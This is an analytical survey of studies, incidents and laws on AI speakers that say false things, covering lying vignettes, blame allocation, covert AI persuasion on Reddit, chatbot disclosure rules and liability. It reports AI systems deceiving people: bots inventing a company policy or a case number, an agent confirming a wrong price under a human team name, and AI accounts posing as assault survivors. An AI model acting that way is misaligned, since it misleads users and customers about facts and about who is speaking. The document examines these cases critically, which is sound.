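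## Studies of how people judge an AI that speaks falsely

Philosophers who argue about whether a machine can lie or deserve blame often appeal to what people ordinarily mean by those words. Researchers can check such appeals by having participants read vignettes, short stories in which a speaker says something untrue, and answer questions such as "Did he lie?" If the speaker is described as a person in some copies and an AI in others, the answers show whether people apply the words differently to the two.

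### A robot at the reception desk

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) told 333 Americans about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want visitors, so he replies, "The manager is currently not in the hotel." Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. In some versions the manager was in her office. In the rest she had just gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

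The table shows how many participants said that Ken lied and how many said that he intended to deceive the guest. The figures for intention follow from the regression Kneer reports.

| Judgement | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Lied, statement false | 92% | 92% |
| Lied, statement accidentally true | 75% | 64% |
| Intended to deceive, statement false | 83% | 85% |
| Intended to deceive, statement accidentally true | 97% | 78% |

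Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the employee, and blamed both less when the statement happened to be true. Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept of lying applies to artificial agents as it does to people. That seems right for plain falsehoods, but when the statement was accidentally true, participants were clearly more willing to attribute an intention to deceive to the employee than to the robot. The 11-point gap in calling the statement a lie could be due to chance, but only 143 people read those versions, too few to rule out a real difference.

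The story also tells participants what Ken thinks, so they only had to decide whether a robot that says the opposite of what it thinks is lying, not whether a robot can think. The study shows that people don't reserve the word "lying" for humans, but not that they believe a chatbot has thoughts to contradict. Philosophers mostly dispute whether it has such thoughts.

Kneer cites some evidence on that question. In a study using moral vignettes, he and Stuart let participants say that an AI had only "knowledge" in scare quotes, but most chose the word without the quotes. However, he and Mikalonytė found that people would not say an AI wanted to make a painting, even when they accepted the painting as art.

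### A chatbot at the airport

Kneer called for replications in other settings, and he now leads a project on what people expect from conversations with AI. The University of Graz's *Kommunikation zwischen Mensch und Maschine* describes a preliminary study from the project with more than 3,000 participants. In its scenario, a traveller asks which gate the flight to Paris leaves from and is told "Gate 42". Across four versions, the speaker knows the answer, guesses correctly, guesses wrongly, or gives the flight's usual gate, which is wrong today.

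Participants generally counted that last answer as successful communication when a person had given it, because the speaker had a good reason for it. They were stricter with a chatbot and accepted only answers that were both correct and truthful.

This is compatible with the hotel study, because Ken says something he thinks is false, while the speaker at the airport makes an honest mistake. The stricter standard may also be sensible. Travellers expect an airport's chatbot to have access to the departure list, so an answer based on what usually happens suggests that somebody set it up badly. However, the university's account gives no percentages, and rating a conversation as unsuccessful is different from blaming the speaker.

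The results for human speakers are also open to dispute. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* discusses earlier vignettes in which Kneer's participants tended to say that people should assert certain false things. Follow-up studies found a flaw in the design, and once the researchers removed it, participants again required assertions to be true. If people are stricter with human speakers than the airport study suggests, the difference in how they judge humans and chatbots may be smaller than it looks. HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary of Kneer's project, lists several more studies comparing the norms of assertion for chatbots and people as in preparation.

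### Believing a speaker and blaming her

Defenders of the assurance view think that believing a speaker is closely connected with holding her to account. In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, Mahr and Csibra (2021) tested whether the two are connected in practice, using only human speakers.

In the first experiment, 427 people read four everyday stories. In one, you have missed a basketball game and ask your two brothers about it, and they give you different scores. Each says "I saw that", "Somebody told me that" or nothing about his source. Participants first rated how likely each statement was when nobody had asserted it, and then how much they believed each brother. After learning that both brothers were wrong, they rated how much they blamed each for misleading them.

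On six-point scales, participants believed a speaker who claimed to have seen something 1.75 points more than one who had heard it from somebody, and blamed him 1.57 points more. Participants who believed one speaker more than the other also tended to blame him more, even after Mahr and Csibra controlled for how likely the statements had seemed. This held, though more weakly, when neither speaker mentioned a source.

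Speakers who mentioned no source did about as well as those who said "I saw that". In a second experiment, with 183 people, when participants later confused these two kinds of statement, they usually remembered a speaker who had given no source as having said he saw it, which may explain the result. In the third experiment, with 159 people, belief again predicted blame, but only for statements that participants remembered as coming with a source. Even then, belief ratings explained only about 1 or 2% of the variation in blame ratings.

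Mahr and Csibra's explanation is that a speaker who says "I saw it" can't pass responsibility to anyone else, so she has more to lose if she is wrong, and listeners can rely on her more. This gives the assurance view some support as a description of ordinary life, because people seem to believe a speaker more when she is answerable for what she says.

It gives much less support to the claim that answerability is a separate source of warrant. Mahr and Csibra acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, with people blaming a speaker more because they had believed him. A reliabilist would also expect listeners to believe an eyewitness more than someone repeating hearsay. And treating a speaker's commitment as a bet fits Maitra and Nolan's staking view better than Moran's version of the assurance view. A better test of Moran's version would compare people David tells about the game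 with people who overhear him, but in the basketball story he always told the participant directly.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people relied more on an AI adviser than on a human one. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. In the one experiment that compared the two kinds of adviser, they relied on the AI 83% of the time and on another participant 65% of the time. If people needed to hold a speaker to account before they believed it, they should have relied on the AI less. The advisers chose their own words, so the AI may have argued better, but people still gave great weight to a speaker they could hardly hold to account.

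An AI's record of accuracy influenced participants only if they could see it. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate AI persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

### Whom people hold responsible

Kneer's participants could blame only Ken. When people can blame more than one party, they divide the blame, and how they divide it depends on what the researchers ask.

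AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a vignette in which a robot caring for a woman with Alzheimer's tells her that her late husband will be home soon. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* reports that when researchers asked participants whether anyone in the story besides the robot was being deceptive, 78.6% named nobody. Most of the others named a programmer or developer.

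The pattern is different when people are asked to assign fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. In each case, the jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Only 36% assigned the AI any fault in either of their two cases. Jurors faulted the AI most often where the company had also helped cause the harm. How human they found the AI systems in their own lives made little difference.

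Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. One juror had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. The second time, this juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. Where courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, this change would cost a victim with a $100,000 loss another $15,000.

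In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received a noticeably larger share of the blame. Many of those jurors had just scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. The figure falls to 27% if only increases beyond that proportional change are counted. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency between two answers to the same question, but the result is worrying for anyone harmed by a chatbot's advice.

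In Kneer, Loi and Christen's *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, participants held human agents more responsible than AI agents for harm, but blamed an AI's supervisors more than a human agent's. Kneer and his co-authors infer that ordinary morality recognises no responsibility gap, since people find someone to blame. As the mock jurors show, the person blamed may be the victim.

People also blame developers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Participants judged a developer who never ran evaluations much like one who ignored the results for profit.

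People who commented on chatbots' mistakes drew similar distinctions. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. They said that confidently making things up was the error most likely to make them stop using a chatbot. Some participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) blamed the programmer, but many criticised the user, who could have ended the conversation or tried another model. A patient who acts on a chatbot's false answer might face the same criticism, but she would have had no reason to try another model if the answer carried a pharmacist's name.

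### Whether people want to know

In *AI-washing* (2025), about 400 people considered a firm that either used AI or didn't, and that either said it did or said it didn't. Feelings of betrayal averaged 4.37 when the firm truthfully said it used no AI, 5.06 when it used AI and admitted it, and 5.51 when it used AI and denied it. Open use of AI therefore added 0.69 points, and the false denial added another 0.45. People minded the concealment, but they seem to have minded the AI at least as much. The study also concerned a firm's denial about its business, which is a different situation from an unlabelled chat window.

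According to HERA, Kürthy and Kneer found that people are more likely to call a story fake news if it deceives them about its source, and that this can matter even when the content is true. The patient who gets a true answer under a false name is also deceived about the source. Most of the news readers studied by Prajod and colleagues wanted to know about AI even if knowing made them less trusting. These findings concern firms and news, so they don't show how many patients would want a chatbot to identify itself before they asked about their medicines.

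### What ordinary usage can settle

Studies like these can refute philosophical claims about what people mean. Kneer's 92% is strong evidence against the argument that a machine cannot lie because everybody understands lying as something only people do. Most of the mock jurors didn't blame the machine, but some did, and they count against the claim that nobody would seriously blame one.

A philosopher can avoid this evidence by saying that she isn't describing ordinary usage, as Almotahari does. He accepts that people may describe very young children as asserting things, and thinks superficial similarities justify this for everyday purposes, but his argument concerns a narrower, theoretical sense of "assertion". That is legitimate, provided that he doesn't cite ordinary usage when it agrees with him.

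A definition can also depart from ordinary usage for practical reasons. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a lie as a false statement selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no effort to make it true. A regulator could apply this to a chatbot without first deciding whether chatbots have beliefs. By this definition, the robot Ken did not lie when the manager had gone out, though 64% of Kneer's participants said he did.

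Popular opinion is a poor guide to what language models are like, because it can change when the models have not. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who had watched a video presenting the models as companions were more inclined to say that the models have intentions and can remember things.

How people use the word "lie" also doesn't determine whether a listener has good reason to believe a speaker. If every patient called a pharmacy chatbot's false answer a lie, its next answer would be no more or less likely to be true, unless the complaints led the pharmacy to improve the chatbot. Similarly, Jones and colleagues' participants went along with a consistently wrong AI about half the time when they had no feedback, but that doesn't show the AI had given them good reason to.

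People's ordinary assumptions matter more in judging whether an unlabelled chat window deceives them, because that depends on whether they expect a person. A survey could measure what patients expect, though the results may change as people get used to chatbots.

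## Cases of concealed AI speech and the rules on disclosure

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI content, so users had good reason to expect that they were talking with humans. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran more than 30 AI accounts there. People objected to the experiment for several easily confused reasons, only some of which concern who was speaking.

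### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary, describes how the accounts worked. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were based only on the post. For others, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had changed minds on the forum. The researchers wrote none of the comments, but they say a researcher reviewed each one before it was posted.

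Many accounts posed as people with invented backgrounds. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify all 1,532 comments that Reddit let the moderators release. About 43% claimed some identity in the first person and 65% appealed to personal experience, but only 4% cited credentials.

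Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The summary reports deltas for 18% of the personalised comments and 17% of the generic ones, against 3% for ordinary users' comments. It also reports that nobody on the forum said they suspected an AI had written the personalised or generic comments. These preliminary figures cover 478 posts and exclude those that users later deleted. A delta records only what a user says about their opinion that day. The difference between 18% and 17% could easily be chance, so the figures give little sign that profiling people made the arguments more persuasive.

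The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed users on 26 April. Users called the experiment "violating" and "infuriating", according to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

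In its first, milder reply to the moderators, the university said it had formally warned the principal investigator, but it described the risks as minimal and the insights as important enough to publish. It later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's rules. That advice was not binding. The researchers at first argued that the study would have been impossible if users had known. They later apologised, dropped their plan to publish and promised to stop using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

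Some complaints were about content. One comment accused members of a religious group of causing the deaths of "hundreds of innocent traders and farmers and villagers", and The Atlantic found others that gave some credit to the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. Readers could have objected to these comments even if a person had written them. The researchers replied that no comment advocated a harmful position, but this answered only the complaints about content.

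Other complaints concerned research ethics. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the researchers had used a model to profile people from their posting history. In their instructions to that model, they falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent. These practices would have been just as objectionable if the researchers had hired students to write the replies.

The invented personal histories are harder to classify. "I am a sexual assault survivor" is false because of who said it, though the falsehood looks like a fault in the content. A human troll could tell the same lie, but an AI account could never have made the claim truthfully, and a researcher who checked the comment before posting must have known that.

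More than a third of the comments did not appeal to personal experience, and many of these probably contained nothing false about their author, so a complaint about them is purely about the speaker. The moderators, who regard the forum as "a decidedly human space", objected to these comments too. Readers who commented on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) disagreed about whether it matters that the speaker is human. One said that the effect came from the words, whoever wrote them, and that everyone on the forum was pseudonymous anyway. Another was willing to change his or her mind online only because there seemed to be a person on the other side. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't debating bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't.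 This worry about damage to a shared practice applies to good arguments as much as to bad ones.

The forum's rule entitled users to expect a human, which also makes it easier to say that silence deceived them. Their anger is good evidence that people regard this as a wrong, but it doesn't show whether someone who awarded a delta to a sound argument had any less reason to accept it.

The researchers might have been able to disclose that the accounts were AI, since labelled bots can take part in debates. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups raised about 8% more distinct arguments when joined by a bot introduced as an AI moderator. The bot made no clear difference when it joined as an ordinary participant, whether or not it was labelled as an AI. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account that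 identified itself as an AI and commented on videos it had fact-checked. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or because they disclosed that the account was an AI. If the disclosure was the cause, YouTube's filter gave bot operators a reason to conceal their use of AI.

Neither project measured how persuasive an AI is when people don't know it is one, which was the question in Zurich. But Velez and colleagues studied covert persuasion with volunteers who knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know its aim. That approach also deceives participants, but it doesn't require an AI to pose as a rape victim.

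### Koko's kind words

Koko is a free service on which people in distress receive short, anonymous messages of support from other users. For a few days in October 2022, it let those helpers use GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Edwards explains in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that a helper could have the model draft a reply, then edit, send or discard it. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 messages this way.

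The trial became notorious in January 2023, when Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described it on Twitter. He wrote that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by people alone, and that response times had halved. But he added that the messages stopped working when people found out a machine had helped write them, because simulated empathy felt empty. Readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI's role from vulnerable people and told them afterward.

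Morris then gave a different account. He told Vice (*Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling*, 2023) that users had known from the start, because each message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with kokobot". According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the "people" who had been put off were Morris and his team, who found the messages "kind of sterile". New Scientist had to revise its article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), accordingly.

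If the second account is right, the case is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. People concluded from it that comfort stops working once the recipient learns that AI was involved, but that conclusion rests on the impressions of a few staff. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher even though a note disclosed the AI, which suggests the opposite. However, Koko published no data, and Morris said that users could choose whether to read the note, so nobody knows how many did.

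John Torous, a psychiatrist quoted by Gizmodo, and the linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Vice, worried about what an untested system might say, though hardly anyone complained about the content of the messages. Bender asked who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the helpers who chose to use the AI. Critics also objected that no ethics board had reviewed the trial. Morris replied that the trial was exempt from the usual requirement for informed consent.

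The complaint about the speaker comes from Koko's promise to connect users with "real people who truly get you". A real person did choose every message, but one of the stock replies that Vice's reporter could send was "I've been there", which is true only if the sender has been. A message of sympathy conveys almost nothing except that somebody cared enough to write. A helper who sends the model's draft because it says what she feels still conveys that, but one who clicks "send" to clear her queue does not. The recipient needs to know how much the helper meant, but can't learn this from a disclosure of AI use such as Koko's note about its bot, which is the same in both cases.

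Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI* describes a later and clearer case of concealment, in which therapists used ChatGPT without telling their clients. One client found that his therapist was typing what he said into it. These clients were paying for a particular person's attention and for confidentiality, so they could object even if the advice was good.

### Customer service under a human name

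In 2025, users of Cursor, a program for writing code, were logged out whenever they switched devices. When they wrote to the company, "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy. Fortune reported that Sam was a bot and had made up the policy. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, others complained about the lack of transparency, and a founder acknowledged the error on Reddit.

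The false policy would have driven customers away whether a bot or an employee had invented it. The name may have made matters worse, since customers who think an employee has looked into their problem have less reason to ask again. But customers could reasonably assume that even a labelled bot on the official support address was stating the company's policy.

A case from July 2026 further separates the two complaints. The toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap meant to tell a customer that the price of 48 rolls would rise from $66 to $69.50, but its email said $69.50 for 24 rolls. When the customer questioned this, a reply from the "Customer Happiness Team" confirmed the wrong price and mentioned the company's wish to be transparent. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that an AI agent had written the reply. The company shut the agent down,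 corrected the price and said it had found the cause.

The original mistake was a typo in the company's own email, and a tired employee might have confirmed it too, so the customer's main complaint is about what the messages said rather than who wrote them. But writing back to the "team" was the obvious way to get a person to check the first message, and the reply gave the impression that a person had checked it, when an AI agent had only repeated the error.

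Mitchell's other examples show that labels don't prevent false content. In April 2026 a video creator who knew he was dealing with Meta's AI on Facebook asked whether it was really passing his request to a human. It said yes and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had misled him, it answered "Yeah, kinda" and said that it had made the number up. The question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with users might have confessed to anything, but he had spent days without a result. Olive, the openly artificial assistant of the Australian supermarket Woolworths, talked to shoppers about its "mother". That is the same kind of falsehood as the Zurich accounts' invented lives, yet it mostly caused amusement, presumably because no shopper believed it. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) treats the episode as a reminder that companies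 remain accountable for what their algorithms do.

### What disclosure laws require

The broadest disclosure rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. It has applied to AI systems in every risk class since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The first amendments to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. They put off most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, but largely left Article 50 alone. The exception is the duty to mark generated content, which the amendments deferred for systems that were on the market before 2 August, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. That extension ended on 2 December 2026.

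The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. The duties in Article 50 are as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | It is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| Mark generated sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | The AI only helps with standard editing |
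| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | Some lawful uses against crime |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | For text, a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

The first duty protects the listener's choice of whom to deal with. It applies even if the answer is true and nobody meant to deceive, so it would cover the patient who received a correct answer from a disguised chatbot. Its weakness is that it falls on the provider, while the pharmacy that bought the chatbot may be the one that signs its messages with a pharmacist's name. Gausen and colleagues found that an operator's instructions could make models hide that they are AI. A pharmacy that disguised its chatbot would probably break the ordinary law against misleading customers.

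The exception to disclosure rules for cases where the use of AI is obvious will probably grow. As people come to expect AI in every chat window, providers will be able to argue that they needn't disclose it, but the people who still expect a person may be the least familiar with AI.

Machine-readable marks do little for the individual reader, who can't see them. They help platforms and researchers sort human from AI text in bulk, so they mainly protect the practice everyone shares. This is close to what Dennett wanted from watermarks. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

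The Act does not require a label on an AI-written article if an editor has checked it and someone takes responsibility for it. Philosophical accounts of machine speech give a similar role to a person who vouches for what the machine says. But an editor can approve a text without reading it closely, and then the reader gets neither a label nor a proper check.

California's bot law, passed in 2018, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law therefore mainly protects people against false content and treats hiding the speaker's identity as a means of delivering it. A chatbot that gave a patient a true answer under a false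 name would not break the law. The Zurich accounts probably would not either, because they sold nothing and supported no candidate.

Later state laws come closer to protecting an interest in the speaker as such:

- Maine passed a law in 2025 against using a chatbot in trade in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless a clear notice says otherwise.
- Utah's rules, from 2024 and 2025, require businesses to disclose an AI when a consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it unasked in sensitive exchanges, such as those involving medical advice.
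- New York and California passed laws in 2025 on companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners. New York's requires regular reminders that the companion is not human, and California's requires them for users known to be minors. These laws are less about belief than about attachment, since a user may have known on the first day and stopped thinking about it by the tenth.
- California passed two laws about health care. One, from 2024, requires clinics and doctors' offices to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The other, from 2025, forbids AI systems to use titles or phrases that falsely suggest a licensed professional is giving the advice.

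Together, the two health laws closely resemble the pharmacist cases. The 2024 law would let a clinic send an AI draft without mentioning the AI if a professional had checked it, and the 2025 law is aimed at AI presented as having a professional's credentials. A patient who sees a professional title infers that the speaker is trained and licensed, and that there is somebody to complain to. The 2025 law protects that inference, which is useful to her on any theory of testimony.

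None of these laws would have addressed everything that went wrong in Zurich. The AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so a similar experiment might be exempt today. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure is not enough, because the accounts built up authority without any basis for it, and they want independent audits of how AI speakers establish credibility. A label also doesn't reveal a speaker's purpose, so it would not have warned the volunteers in Velez and colleagues' study.

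### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page stating that Air Canada would not reduce a fare after the journey. Moffatt booked and flew, then applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused.

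Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

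The ruling makes the airline answerable to the listener without deciding whether a chatbot can assert anything. The tribunal didn't need to address that question, since a misprinted page would have led to the same result. Philosophers can accept the outcome whether they think that the airline spoke through its chatbot or that the chatbot was a faulty instrument on the airline's premises. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it compensates only people who lost something by relying on a false statement, so the patient who got a true answer under a pharmacist's name would have no such claim.

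*The Bot Gave Away the Store* reaches a similar result through the law of agency. A business can be bound by what it led customers to believe its agent could do, even if the agent lacked permission. This is called apparent authority. A shop that puts a chatbot on its official help page invites customers to treat the chatbot's offers as the shop's own. But the customer's reliance must be reasonable. According to Mitchell, a former employee of X talked a car dealer's bot into selling him a Chevrolet for a dollar. Someone who does that knows the dealer hasn't agreed to the sale.

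Cardiff University's *Philosophical Foundations for Chatbot Regulation* (2024) tries to derive rules from the philosophy of testimony. It starts from Freiman's distinction between beliefs based on human testimony and beliefs based on technology, and recommends that chatbots announce that they are not human, that companies never charge extra for access to a person, and that companies be liable for what their systems output. The rules are sensible, but the distinction does little to support them. A reliabilist could want the announcement so that listeners know which track record applies, and a defender of the assurance view could want it so that listeners know nobody has given their word. Liability makes companies more careful, which a reliabilist should welcome, and gives customers someone to hold to account. Since both sides can endorse the same law, its success would not show which side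 is right.

### Machine statements as evidence in court

Courts developed their rules about when to believe a speaker with people in mind. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that what it says is true. Common-law courts have traditionally been wary of it because the speaker was not under oath and the other side can't question her. If a witness says "Jones told me the light was red", the opposing lawyer can test the witness's memory of the conversation but not Jones's eyesight.

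Most machine output falls outside the hearsay rule by definition. The Criminal Justice Act 2003, which governs criminal trials in England and Wales, defines a statement as a representation made "by a person", and the US Federal Rules of Evidence also require a person to have made it. A thermometer's reading is not hearsay, since there is nobody to cross-examine. But under the English Act, if the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate.

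That condition works well for a breath-testing device set by a technician. It works badly for a language model, because the model's answer may depend on the writing of millions of people, and nobody could prove that all of it was accurate. Courts could say that the answer doesn't depend on any particular piece of that writing, but this would leave hardly any safeguard. In England, where courts presumed that computers worked properly, judges and juries convicted hundreds of people who ran post offices, largely on figures from a faulty accounting system called Horizon.

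Zhou (2025), in *Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted*, agrees that courts should not accept a chatbot's opinion as testimony. Zhou argues that a judge could not justifiably believe a chatbot's statement as testimony because a chatbot cannot have a moral motivation, rather than because it cannot be cross-examined. This resembles the view that only an accountable speaker can give her word. Zhou's argument leaves open whether a judge could treat the same output like a laboratory result, after hearing how often the system is wrong. American rule-makers took roughly that approach in 2025, when they published for comment a rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the standards for expert witnesses if no expert presents it. The court would ask about data and methods without having to decide what kind of speaker the machine was.

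The hearsay rule also matters less in disputes about chatbots than one might expect. If the patient sued her pharmacy over a wrong answer, she would use the message to prove that the pharmacy had sent it, not that her medicines were safe. Moffatt likewise used a screenshot to show that the chatbot had given him false information.

### A person behind the paper

Scientific conferences have to decide whether to believe papers before they can check them, and they are trying several substitutes for trust in the author. The simplest is to have authors declare their use of AI. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires a section on AI use in every paper. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists common research tasks and the extent to which authors must disclose AI help with each. Feige (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, proposes a similar rule for his field,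 under which researchers could choose their own tools but would have to report how much they had used AI.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that sponsors many conferences, by contrast no longer expects authors to disclose every use of a language model. Its updated authorship policy, which one of those conferences, SIGCSE TS, quotes in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, also sets out what responsible use involves. Reviewers learn very little from a statement that an author used AI when nearly everyone uses it for something.

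Declarations also fail when authors don't make them honestly. In 2026, so many submissions to the position-paper track at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, appeared to break its AI policy that the organisers decided they couldn't rely on authors' declarations alone. They are introducing audits in which authors show where their text came from. Similarly, the EA Forum turned to detection software after authors endorsed posts they had barely worked on, whereas LessWrong requires authors to put AI text in marked blocks. Detection software can give readers some evidence of how a text was produced, but not of whether its author believes it.

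The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference allows both authors and reviewers to use AI, but an author must record a video explaining each submission. Submissions are also public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

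The video tests understanding, so an author passes if she can explain a proof that an AI found, and should fail if she can't explain her paper, even if she wrote every sentence herself. That suits mathematics, where a reader wants to know whether a proof is right and why it works, and who thought of it first matters mainly for credit. An author who publicly puts her name to a bad paper also has something to lose, and the limit of five keeps her from spreading that risk over 50 submissions.

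However, a video is a weaker check than a conversation, because an author could read out a script that an AI had written, and nobody can interrupt to ask why a step follows. When a proof comes with code that a computer has checked, the video adds little reason to think the theorem is true, though someone still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. A video is most valuable for the many papers without such code, where a reviewer who gets stuck needs to be able to ask someone who has shown at least once that she could answer.
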